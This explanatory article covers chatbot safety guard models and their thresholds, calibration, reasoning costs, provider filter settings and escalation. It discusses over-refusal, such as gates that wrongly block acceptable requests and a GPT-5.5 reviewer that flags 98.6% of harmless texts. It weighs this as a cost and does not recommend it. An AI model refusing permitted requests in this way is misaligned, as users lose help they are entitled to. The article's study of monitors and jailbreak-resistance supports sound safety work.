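According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team split the data in half and trained classifiers on the first half, using two mixes of safe and unsafe examples to make some stricter than others. It then ran them on the second half and labelled a text controversial if the strict and lenient verdicts conflicted. The team swapped the halves and repeated the process to label the rest, then used a larger model to help correct errors in the labels.

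The label therefore identifies texts near the boundary between two classifiers, which may not be the texts people would argue about. A harmless but confusingly worded request could get the same label as a request on which two companies have opposite policies.

Qwen3Guard has a token-by-token version and a whole-response version, Qwen3Guard-Gen. Qwen3Guard-Gen takes a list of safety categories and the conversation as input, and outputs one of the three labels and the category of harm. For a response, it also outputs whether the chatbot refused. A deployer can count "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode) without retraining the guard.

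To measure the effect, the team compared a 4-billion-parameter version with one trained on only two labels. The figures are F1 scores:

| Test set | Two labels only | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis (requests) | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| ToxicChat (requests) | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation (requests) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| SafeRLHF (responses) | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |
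| BeaverTails (responses) | 86.0 | 86.6 | 84.8 |

The right setting beats the two-label model in every row, and the wrong one does worse. The choice generally matters more for requests than for responses. The Qwen team suggests that some test sets label a borderline request as safe on the assumption that the chatbot will answer it safely, while others label it as unsafe so that it can be blocked before the chatbot answers.

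The published averages may make the label look more useful than it is in practice. The largest Qwen3Guard model has a reported average of 90.0 on seven English sets of requests, but the team picked the better mode for each set after seeing the results. The average is 86.2 with strict mode throughout and 86.3 with loose mode. HaloGuard's developers used the strict figures in their comparison, so their 4.7-point lead over this model would shrink to 0.9 if Qwen3Guard were scored in its better mode on each set. A deployer has only one policy to satisfy and can test both modes on its own labelled examples.

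### Four kinds of scorer

HaloGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen are generative language models trained to write a verdict. A small encoder with a classifier attached, as in Reflex-Guard, calculates a probability instead. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the policy and the text in its instructions. A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's activations while that model handles the conversation.

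| Scorer | Input | Cost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder | The text, often up to a short limit | One pass through a small model | A probability for each label |
| Generative guard model | The text, with fixed categories or a supplied policy | A pass through a larger model, plus the tokens it writes | A label, often with a category and sometimes reasons |
| Prompted judge | The text and any policy that fits in the prompt | Usually the highest per check, but no training | Whatever the prompt requests, such as a verdict or a list of broken rules |
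| Probe | The main model's activations | Very little, because the main model has already read the text | A score, with no explanation |

Probes seem to add the least overhead, judging by PGuard, but they need access to the main model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. They also have to be retrained for each new model. Anthropic said in 2025 that its generated examples could also train probes, but that it was unclear whether probes alone could resist jailbreaks as well as its classifiers did.

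A prompted judge is the easiest to set up, but a trained classifier can outperform it. Anthropic compared its trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted in three ways. The trained classifiers used a smaller model but blocked more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and needed less compute. Asking the judge to reason in writing took especially large amounts of compute, because it wrote about 483 tokens to check an average exchange, in which the chatbot's answer was 607 tokens long.

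Newer general-purpose models are more competitive. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested guards at the bank Capital One. Google's Gemma 4, a general-purpose model with 26 billion parameters, reached an average F1 of 90.3 without training as a guard, compared with 74.6 for Llama Guard 3. Each check took Gemma 4 3.91 seconds and Llama Guard 3 0.83 seconds. Part of the gap in F1 may come from Llama Guard's fixed categories, which did not always match the policies in the test. The test sets also differ from Anthropic's, which consisted of attempts to get past a safeguard.

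Long policies are still difficult for judges. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave models 1,000 conversations and asked them to list every rule that each one broke. The policies came in three levels of difficulty:

- About 16 independent rules. GPT-5.5, which had the best overall score, found exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases.
- About 29 rules, some of which created exceptions or extra conditions for others. Its success rate fell to 35.3%.
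- About 33 rules written in terms of invented concepts, which the model had to learn from the policy. It succeeded in 12.9% of cases.

The larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2% at the three levels. When Zhang and colleagues asked it about one rule at a time and supplied the related rules, its score at the middle level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model could apply many of the rules but could not keep track of them all at once. But checking rules separately means running the model dozens of times per conversation.

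Most gates do not need an exact match, since a gate that finds five of six broken rules will still block the response. With independent rules, models often matched a keyword but missed the context, for example by treating a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it endorsed. Similarity scores have much the same weakness, and using a capable judge does not remove it entirely.

### Whether written reasoning helps

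Many recent guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This is meant to improve their decisions, as it does in mathematics, but it also makes them slower. Until recently, there was little direct evidence that it made them more accurate.

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) tested this with 127,465 examples that included both a verdict and written reasoning. Na trained the same model twice with the same data and schedule, once to write the reasoning before the verdict and once to write only the verdict. On a 1.24-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, the average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. On the smaller T5 model, reasoning lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97, but Na puts less weight on that result because T5 may have had trouble generating long outputs.

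Na also trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters that generates no text. It averaged 82.90, slightly above the 82.05 of GuardReasoner-1B, a published reasoning guard trained on the same examples. The difference was much larger when thresholds allowed a false-positive rate of only 1%. LeanGuard then caught 44.8% of harmful texts, compared with 10.1% for GuardReasoner-1B. GuardReasoner-1B gave most texts a score near 0 or 1, so its scores were little help in ranking the texts it was most confident about.

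Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation, using this formula:

$$\frac{\text{cost of reasoning guard}}{\text{cost of encoder}}\gtrsim (T+1)\cdot\frac{|\theta|}{|\phi|}$$

T is the number of tokens the guard generates, and |θ| and |φ| are the numbers of parameters in the guard and the encoder. The formula assumes that the guard reprocesses the whole input for every token it generates. Most deployed systems avoid this by storing earlier calculations, so the real saving is probably much smaller. In Kazemi Rad and colleagues' timings, a guard called DynaGuard took 2.34 seconds without reasoning and 6.73 seconds with it. That delay would still matter in a chatbot that checks every message.

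To explain why reasoning made no difference, Na had the guard write its reasoning several times for each text. The majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of texts. Na takes this as a sign that the verdict is set before the reasoning is written and that the reasoning only justifies it. But reasoning that reliably led to the right answer would also give the same verdict each time. Na's second test, which used a probe to read the guard's activations as it wrote, is more convincing. The average confidence that a text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict.

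*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar result for guards that check images as well as text. A guard that produced only a label matched a reasoning guard on a standard set of responses.

Na's comparison covers short texts and a fixed idea of harm, and Na predicted that reasoning would help more with policies that have several steps or interacting rules. Kazemi Rad and colleagues (2026) found support for this prediction. They gave guards a list of policies and sorted decisions into easy and hard by how often three other models agreed on the verdict. Reasoning made little difference on the easy decisions. On the hard ones, it raised F1 by 7 to 9 points for a small Gemma model at two stages of training, and from 21.8 to 44.9 for a small NVIDIA model after full training.

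The NVIDIA model was still wrong very often on hard cases, and reasoning sometimes made its verdicts worse. By the end of training, when the Gemma model used its optional reasoning step, it corrected a wrong verdict about 23% of the time and changed a correct one to a wrong one about 17% of the time. When the team raised the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model's reasoning effort from low to high, its average F1 fell from 90.5 to 82.0, and the time per check rose from 8 seconds to 63.

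The team trained AdaGuard to write out its reasoning only when it predicts that a decision is hard, and it makes this prediction separately for each policy. This version averaged an F1 of 90.3 and took 7.45 seconds per check. Always reasoning gave 89.7 in 11.55 seconds, and never reasoning gave 89.3 in 2.64 seconds. For many chatbots, gaining one point of F1 over the version that never reasons would not be worth nearly five more seconds of waiting, but it might be for a bank with complicated rules about financial advice.

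Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger model. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high barely changed its results on independent rules. But it gained 5.5 points on interacting rules and 14.5 on policies with invented concepts, on a score that gives credit for near matches.

Reasoning may also help a guard follow the policy it receives more closely. *LPG* (2026) describes a test in which the developers deleted from the policy only the rules that each unsafe text broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. A small Qwen model changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and a reasoning version did so in 82%. DynaGuard, a guard built to follow supplied policies, changed its verdict in only 36%, which suggests that it often relied on what it had learned in training about which texts are harmful.

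A guard model may be able to keep the benefit of reasoning without writing it out. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-Guard, which learns from a teacher model that reasons in words, but LR-Guard does the equivalent work in its internal representations. It scored higher than the teacher in six of nine comparisons on requests.

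Some operators will want written reasons anyway, to explain a block to a customer or an auditor. Na suggests using a fast encoder for the verdict and generating an explanation only when someone asks for one. Such an explanation could help a reviewer decide whether the block was justified, but it would not record how the encoder reached its verdict.

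## Setting the threshold

Guard models often come with a default threshold of 0.5, so the gate blocks a text if it is more likely to be harmful than not. This suits an operator who considers a wrongful block as bad as a missed harm. Most operators consider one error worse than the other, and they can work out how far to move the threshold with a short calculation.

### The cost of each error

Let p be the probability that a text is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If the gate blocks the text, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so blocking costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Releasing the text costs p × C_FN on average. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

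$$p\,C_{FN}>(1-p)\,C_{FP}$$

which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The losses from the two errors can be in any unit, because only their ratio matters. If an operator considers a missed harm 20 times as bad as a wrongful block, the losses are 20 and 1, and the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. For a text with a 10% chance of being harmful, the expected loss is 0.9 if the gate blocks it and 2 if the gate releases it, so the gate should block it. For a text with a 3% chance, the expected losses are 0.97 and 0.6, so the gate should release it.

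This gate will block some texts that are 95% likely to be acceptable, because the operator considers releasing an unacceptable text much worse than blocking an acceptable one. People whose texts are blocked may mistake this for a malfunction.

An operator can also apply the rule in reverse, to find how bad a miss would have to be, relative to a wrongful block, to justify a threshold already in use. Reflex-Guard, the embedding classifier, blocks at 0.25, which is the right threshold if the operator considers a miss three times as bad as a wrongful block.

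One ratio rarely suits every kind of harm. An operator might think that failing to block a crude insult is as bad as a wrongful block, which gives a threshold of 0.5, but that failing to block instructions for a nerve agent is 1,000 times worse, which gives a threshold of about 0.001. A gate with a separate score for each category can apply both thresholds.

### Whether the score is a probability

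The rule needs a calibrated score, meaning one that matches how often texts with that score are harmful. For example, about 5% of the texts that a calibrated guard scores at 0.05 are harmful.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort a guard's verdicts into groups, or bins, by how confident the guard was, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

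$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, N is the total number of verdicts, acc(b) is the share of the bin's verdicts that were right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Suppose a guard gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 51 (85%) right. It gives another 40 with 70% confidence and gets 28 (70%) right. The gap is 10 points in the first bin and zero in the second. The first bin holds 60% of the verdicts, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10, or 6%.

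Guard models tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence. Even the better guards it tested had an average expected calibration error above 10%.

Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guards on seven test sets. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 8.75%, for their own LLaDA-Guard, to 25.77%, for a small IBM model. A guard can also rank texts well but assign them inaccurate probabilities. The largest Qwen3Guard model was the best of the 13 at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, but its ECE was 13.84%.

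An average ECE also hides large differences between test sets. The same Qwen3Guard model had an ECE of 3.2% on one set of responses and 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation set. Part of the second figure may come from a policy mismatch, because Lek and colleagues ran the guard in strict mode, and the Qwen team's results suggest OpenAI's labels fit the loose mode better.

Two guards with similar ECEs can also make very different mistakes. Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's NemoGuard both had an ECE of about 12.7%, but Llama Guard 4's log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily, was more than three times NemoGuard's.

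Overconfidence matters most when the threshold is very low. If 6% of the texts that a guard scores at 0.01 are harmful, a gate with a threshold of 0.048 releases all of these texts, although under the cost rule it should block them. ECE averages over the whole range of scores, so an operator with a low threshold needs to check the guard's low scores separately.

Temperature scaling is a cheap partial repair. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes the method, which converts the probability p to a raw score, divides it by a number T and converts it back:

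$$p'=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Developers choose the T that best fits the probabilities to a set of labelled examples. A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. With T = 2, for instance, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.01 becomes 0.09, which is enough to turn a release into a block under the rule above. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a single temperature reduced a label-only guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. Scaling leaves the order of the texts unchanged, so it cannot correct a guard that ranks them badly.

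### When harm is rare

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its gate catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 900 | 9,990 |
| Released | 100 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The gate blocks 10,890 requests, of which only 900, about 8%, are harmful. On a test set in which half the requests were harmful, 99% of its blocks would be correct. The gate has the same error rates in both cases, but ordinary traffic contains so many acceptable requests that the 1% it wrongly blocks outnumber all the harmful ones.

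A gate can be worth having even if 92% of its blocks are wrong. If a wrongful block counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 20, the gate's errors add up to 9,990 + 100 × 20 = 11,990 units, compared with 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 without a gate. But if a miss were only ten times as bad as a wrongful block, the totals would be 10,990 with the gate and 10,000 without it, and the operator would do better to raise the threshold or switch the gate off. The gate breaks even when a miss is about 11 times as bad as a wrongful block.

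The rarity of harm also affects calibration. LLaDA-Guard compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text, and converts the result to a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Operators can correct for this with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to write in odds (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm):

$$\text{odds in real traffic}=\text{odds on a balanced set}\times\frac{\text{harmful share}}{\text{acceptable share}}$$

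On a balanced set, a score of 0.9 means the odds that the text is harmful are 9 to 1. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the odds become 9 × 1/999, a probability of about 0.9%. If releasing harmful text is 20 times as bad as withholding harmless text, the threshold on the true probability is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the gate should release this text. That threshold corresponds to 0.98 on the uncorrected score.

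An operator who set the threshold directly to 0.048 would therefore get a far stricter gate than the costs justify. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because it always leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5. The correction assumes that real harmful and harmless texts resemble those in the balanced set, and it requires knowing what share of traffic is harmful. Lek and colleagues kept the standard threshold of 0.5 in their tests partly because that share is often unknown.

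### Fixing the false-positive rate first

Teams often start by setting a false-positive budget, the share of acceptable texts they are willing to block, because the consequences of errors and the proportion of harmful traffic are both hard to estimate. A team with a budget of 1% sets the lowest threshold that blocks no more than 1% of acceptable texts, then measures how much harmful text the gate catches.

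To find the threshold, the team collects acceptable texts from its own traffic, scores them and sorts the scores. With 1,000 texts and a false-positive limit of 1%, the gate may block ten, so the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest score. A sample of 1,000 is rather small for this purpose, because if ten texts exceed the threshold, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%.

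False positives are also much easier to monitor than misses. When nearly all traffic is acceptable, the share of all requests that the gate blocks is close to its false-positive rate. In the example above, the gate blocks 1.09% of requests, and its false-positive rate is 1%. Someone would have to read nearly 10,000 released requests, on average, to find one of the 100 misses.

A budget requires only a score that ranks texts well, not calibrated probabilities. In theory, the best score is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the text if it came from the harmful group divided by the probability of seeing it if it came from the harmless group. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, no test with the same false-positive rate catches more harm than a threshold on this ratio. LLaDA-Guard's score estimates the ratio, but the guarantee holds only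 for the true ratio.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a budget can change a comparison between guards. Its classifier, from the company Reflection, helps teams review logged conversations and gives each request or response 14 scores, one per category of harm. The paper compares it with seven open models on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests.

They first compared F1 scores at each model's default decision. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts flagged):

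$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

They then set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the safe requests, and again with a limit of 10%. These are the results for Iris and the three general-purpose models:

| Model | F1 at default | Safe requests flagged at default | Harmful requests caught at 5% limit | Harmful requests caught at 10% limit |
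|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 11.1% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% |

Iris and DeepSeek have almost the same F1, and at the 10% limit they catch almost the same share of harmful requests. At the 5% limit, Iris catches a share 32 percentage points higher than DeepSeek's. Tightening the limit from 10% to 5% means flagging about 86 fewer safe requests, but DeepSeek then misses 602 of the 1,291 harmful requests it had caught, while Iris misses 148 of 1,310.

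F1 measures a guard's performance at a single threshold, so it could not have shown this difference. DeepSeek writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and its scores cluster near 0 and 1, as GuardReasoner-1B's did. A threshold high enough to exclude the false positives therefore also excludes many correct detections.

Lowering the reasoning effort does not help every model. At the 5% limit, DeepSeek caught 55.1% of harmful requests at a lower effort and Qwen3.8 caught 70.6%, both more than at full effort, but GLM caught 10 percentage points fewer. A team using a reasoning model with a strict limit has to test both settings.

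The comparison favours Iris in some ways. Reflection wrote the policy, built the test set and trained Iris on the policy, while most of the other models had only a copy of the policy in their prompts. Those models were also built to give verdicts, so Ovalle and colleagues had to derive scores from the probabilities of the verdict words. They chose each threshold on the same items they used to evaluate the models, but when they repeated the comparison with separate items, no result at the 5% limit changed by more than 1.2 points.

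A 5% limit would be very loose for a gate that blocks live answers, since it would allow 50,000 wrongful blocks per million acceptable requests. It makes more sense for Iris, which sends logged conversations to reviewers. A threshold that flags 5% of the test's safe requests would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary conversations, because many of those requests are deliberately borderline.

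A single limit can also produce a poor balance between categories. At the 5% limit, Iris caught 87.5% of harmful requests about fraud but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons, where a miss could do the most damage. A team can use the 14 scores to set a lower threshold for chemical weapons and accept more false positives there.

### A misplaced threshold or a bad ranking

When a gate makes too many errors, the threshold may be in the wrong place, or the score may rank texts badly. Suppose two harmless texts score 0.10 and 0.20, and two harmful ones score 0.40 and 0.45. A threshold of 0.50 misses both harmful texts, but a threshold of 0.30 classifies all four correctly. If the harmless texts instead score 0.10 and 0.30 and the harmful ones 0.15 and 0.40, no threshold separates them, and the team needs a better guard.

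*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports both problems in the model of the same name, a small guard for Russian and English with a threshold equivalent to 0.5. The model's AUROC, the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.985 on a Russian set of matched harmful and harmless topics and 0.888 on Aegis-2.0, a set of English conversations.

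The developers then looked for better thresholds. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe texts, which ranges from 0 to 1. Even when they used the correct labels to choose the best threshold for each set, macro-F1 rose by no more than 0.003. Moving the threshold will therefore not fix the guard's weakness in English, which is mostly a problem with how it ranks texts.

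For a group of Russian responses, however, moving the threshold raised macro-F1 by 0.061 from 0.821. The guard ranked these responses better than its original verdicts indicated. But only 61 of the 945 responses were harmful, so some of the gain may come from fitting the threshold to a few examples.

The false-positive rate at the default threshold also varied widely with the kind of text. It was 1.6% on clean Russian requests and 26.2% on requests that imitate typing with the wrong keyboard layout. The rate was highest on a set that the developers had kept aside until the model was final, where the guard flagged 40 of 71 safe replies (56.3%). On the two sets of responses used during development, the rate had been 4.3% and 19.3%.

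Many of those safe replies continued a jailbreak's role-play without harmful content, which may be why the guard misclassified them. The sample is small, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval is 44.8%. A team that set its budget on the development sets would have had no warning of this. Oblakov et al. and Ovalle et al. both advise operators to test on their own traffic.

### Thresholds that providers offer

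Developers who rent a model from a large provider usually choose from a few named levels. In Google's *Safety settings*, the filters for Gemini models rate the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. For each of five categories, including hate speech and dangerous content, the developer can block text rated high only, medium and above, or low and above, or turn the filter off. "Off" is the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers them safe enough for most uses without the filter. Developers cannot adjust the protections against certain core harms, such as content that endangers children.

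These filters estimate how likely a text is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would consider the second more severe. In the cost rule, the filter estimates p but treats C_FN as the same for every text in a category.

The version of Gemini on Google's cloud platform does take severity into account. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the default method blocks a text if either the probability or the severity of harm reaches the chosen level. The cost rule would multiply the two, so a text with a tiny probability of severe harm could still pass. Blocking on either measure is simpler but will stop more of these texts.

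Microsoft's filters sort hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content into four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. By default, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, they block medium and high severity content in both requests and responses. Any customer can make the filters stricter or looser, but turning them off requires Microsoft's approval.

The strictest setting also blocks low-severity content. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The default setting would let that message through, and the strictest would block it. An operator who chose the strictest setting to protect vulnerable users could turn them away, which would be a very harmful false positive.

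The names of the settings can also mislead. In its newer guardrails documentation, Microsoft calls the "Low" threshold the least restrictive and "High" the most restrictive. But according to the same table, "Low" flags everything of low severity and above, while "High" flags only the most severe content. "Low" is therefore the strictest setting, and a developer who relied on the labels would get the opposite of what they wanted.

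### Refusal rates in China's national standard

China has put numbers on both kinds of error. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, took effect on November 1, 2025. Its main text requires services to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal or "unhealthy" content, and to answer all others. A reference appendix on testing gives the figures:

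- The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.
- It should refuse no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer.

The provider keeps two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer, and updates them monthly. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The questions to refuse cover 17 risks, from inciting the overthrow of the socialist system to discrimination by age or occupation. The questions to answer must include sensitive but permitted subjects, such as China's political system and history, ethnicity, and gender. This prevents a provider from passing by refusing everything near a forbidden topic.

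With 300 questions, a model can wrongly refuse 15 and still pass. A model with a true wrongful-refusal rate of 7% on such questions would pass this part of the test by luck about one time in ten. The appendix refers to refusals by the model, so it is unclear whether a block by a separate gate would count.

The two limits would be inadequate settings for a gate on ordinary traffic. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 requests, a gate that exactly met them would correctly block 950 requests and wrongly block 49,950, so fewer than 2% of its blocks would be correct. A service that passes the test would probably do much better in daily use, because most people's questions are less sensitive than those in the bank.

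## The ambiguous middle: second checks, escalation and human review

A guard model may give a text a middling score because it can't reliably classify a case that most people would find easy, or because the case is one that people disagree about. The score alone doesn't show which is true. A better classifier would settle the easy case, but the disputed one needs a clearer policy or a decision about whose judgement should count.

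Suppose a guard trained mostly on English gives a score of 0.5 to a request in Tamil for a lentil recipe. Anyone who reads Tamil could release it at once. Now suppose the guard gives the same score to a woman's question about how to hide dementia medicine in her father's food because he refuses to take it. An answer might help her drug him against his will, but a refusal might leave him untreated and her without advice. Reading her message more carefully would not resolve that conflict.

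Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, argue that safety training mostly treats requests as either safe or unsafe, which fails for dilemmas, where every available response has some bad consequence. Their argument is about training, but a gate with only two classes has the same problem. The gate can't release every dilemma, because people can present a request for dangerous instructions as a moral choice. Chua and colleagues therefore distinguish responses that someone could act on from responses that only discuss the ethics. A gate can check the draft for this difference even when the request is ambiguous. In a self-published article, *The Code That Could Save Lives*, Goukassian proposes a "proceed, pause, refuse" scheme for such cases and claims a 68% reduction in harmful decisions, but the article doesn't include the test scenarios or the scoring method.

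People also disagree about many of the texts that guard models misclassify. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people rated prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two raters differed, they were usually one step apart on a four-point scale.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found a similar pattern outside AI safety. Thirteen language models and three doctoral students used the same written rules to classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided the students. Clarifying a vague rule made the students agree more with each other and with the models.

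An operator could run two or three different guards on a doubtful text. If the guards disagree, there is a fair chance that people would too, which the operator could not tell from a single middling score. The Qwen team similarly used disagreement between classifiers to create Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label.

Knowing that people disagree is still not enough to decide what to do. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give three reasons why raters reach different verdicts on safety:

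- Someone has misunderstood the task, for example by judging the user's request when the instructions said to judge the reply. Better training and quality control can fix this.
- The policy is unclear. A ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a teacher may quote some. Someone has to rewrite the rule.
- The raters hold different values. Rewriting the rule then means choosing between them.

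Disagreements caused by a vague rule are hard to separate from conflicts of values, because clarifying the rule often involves a moral choice. A majority vote produces a verdict in either case, as it does when a reviewer has simply made a mistake, but it doesn't show which of the three caused the disagreement. Asking for another opinion is a good way to correct mistakes, but in a conflict of values it may only show which side has more reviewers on duty.

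### When a second check is worth its cost

A second check costs computing, delay or somebody's time. Let r be that cost, in the same units as C_FP and C_FN, and suppose for now that the check always gives the right answer. Releasing and blocking a text still cost p × C_FN and (1 − p) × C_FP on average, while checking it costs r whatever p is. Checking is the cheapest option when

$$\frac{r}{C_{FN}}<p<1-\frac{r}{C_{FP}}$$

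This is a version of Chow's 1970 rule for classifiers that may decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the simplest form, in which either error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, so the classifier declines whenever p is between c and 1 − c. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the version in which the two errors have different losses.

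With the costs from the previous section, 20 for a miss and 1 for a wrongful block, and a check that costs 0.2, the ambiguous band runs from 0.01 to 0.80. These are the average costs for four texts:

| Probability of harm | Release | Block | Check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.20 | Release |
| 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.20 | Check |
| 0.30 | 6.00 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Check |
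| 0.90 | 18.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Block |

Without a second check, the gate would block everything above 0.048. Most of the band lies above that point, so over most of its range the check lets through texts that the gate would otherwise block. A large share of the checked texts may still fall in the narrow strip between 0.01 and 0.048, because ordinary traffic is mostly harmless.

As r rises, the two thresholds move towards each other, and they meet at 0.048 when r reaches

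$$\frac{C_{FP}\,C_{FN}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}=\frac{20}{21}\approx0.95$$

The gate should never use a check that adds more loss than this. Like the single threshold, the band depends on a calibrated score.

### When the second check can be wrong

No real reviewer is always right. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests treating the cost of passing on a case as a fixed fee plus a charge for the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer misses a share m of harmful texts and wrongly blocks a share f of acceptable ones, a check costs

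$$r+p\,m\,C_{FN}+(1-p)\,f\,C_{FP}$$

Comparing this with the cost of releasing and the cost of blocking gives a new band:

$$\frac{r+f\,C_{FP}}{(1-m)\,C_{FN}+f\,C_{FP}}<p<\frac{(1-f)\,C_{FP}-r}{(1-f)\,C_{FP}+m\,C_{FN}}$$

If the reviewer gets one case in ten wrong in each direction, the band where review is worthwhile shrinks from 0.01–0.80 to about 0.017–0.24. For a text with p = 0.5, blocking has an expected loss of 0.5. Review has an expected loss of 1.25: 0.2 for the check itself, 1.0 for the chance that the reviewer releases something harmful, and 0.05 for the chance of a wrongful block. When the loss from a miss is very large, blocking a text that is quite likely to be harmful is better than sending it to even a fairly good reviewer.

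The values of m and f should come from texts inside the band, because a reviewer who is 95% accurate on a general test may do much worse on texts that the gate could not classify confidently. A second classifier trained on the same data as the gate may repeat the gate's mistakes. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) allows for an expert with information that the classifier lacks. Such information is probably the best reason to pass a case on. For a chatbot, it could be the draft, the earlier conversation or who has permission to see what.

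Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, show how badly this arrangement can perform when the reviewer is over-cautious. They tested three fast gates for prompt injection on 47,611 texts: two versions of Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, and Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question with a probability. The gates passed their uncertain cases to GPT-5.5 for review.

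The team had set the reviewer's threshold to avoid misses, and it missed no attacks in the calibration data, but it flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts. To cut the whole system's misses to 1%, each gate had to send more than 91.8% of all texts to the reviewer, and the system then blocked between 41% and 46% of the harmless ones. Under the costs used above, a reviewer that flags 98.6% of harmless texts is not worth consulting at any gate score, because it clears almost none of them.

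The gates also made high-confidence errors. The larger Prompt Guard model gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of about 0.01. A review band around the middle of the scale misses harmful texts with scores that low, so the team had to widen the band until it covered nearly everything. Attacks made up 88% of the test set, so these rates would not apply to ordinary traffic. But other teams can look for the same problem in their own data by checking the scores of the harmful texts their gate missed before paying for a reviewer.

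### Checking the draft when the request is doubtful

A request can look alarming and still get a harmless answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had another model judge each response. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful response from at least one model, and only 18 prompts drew one from all seven. The prompt and response labels matched in 50.46% of cases.

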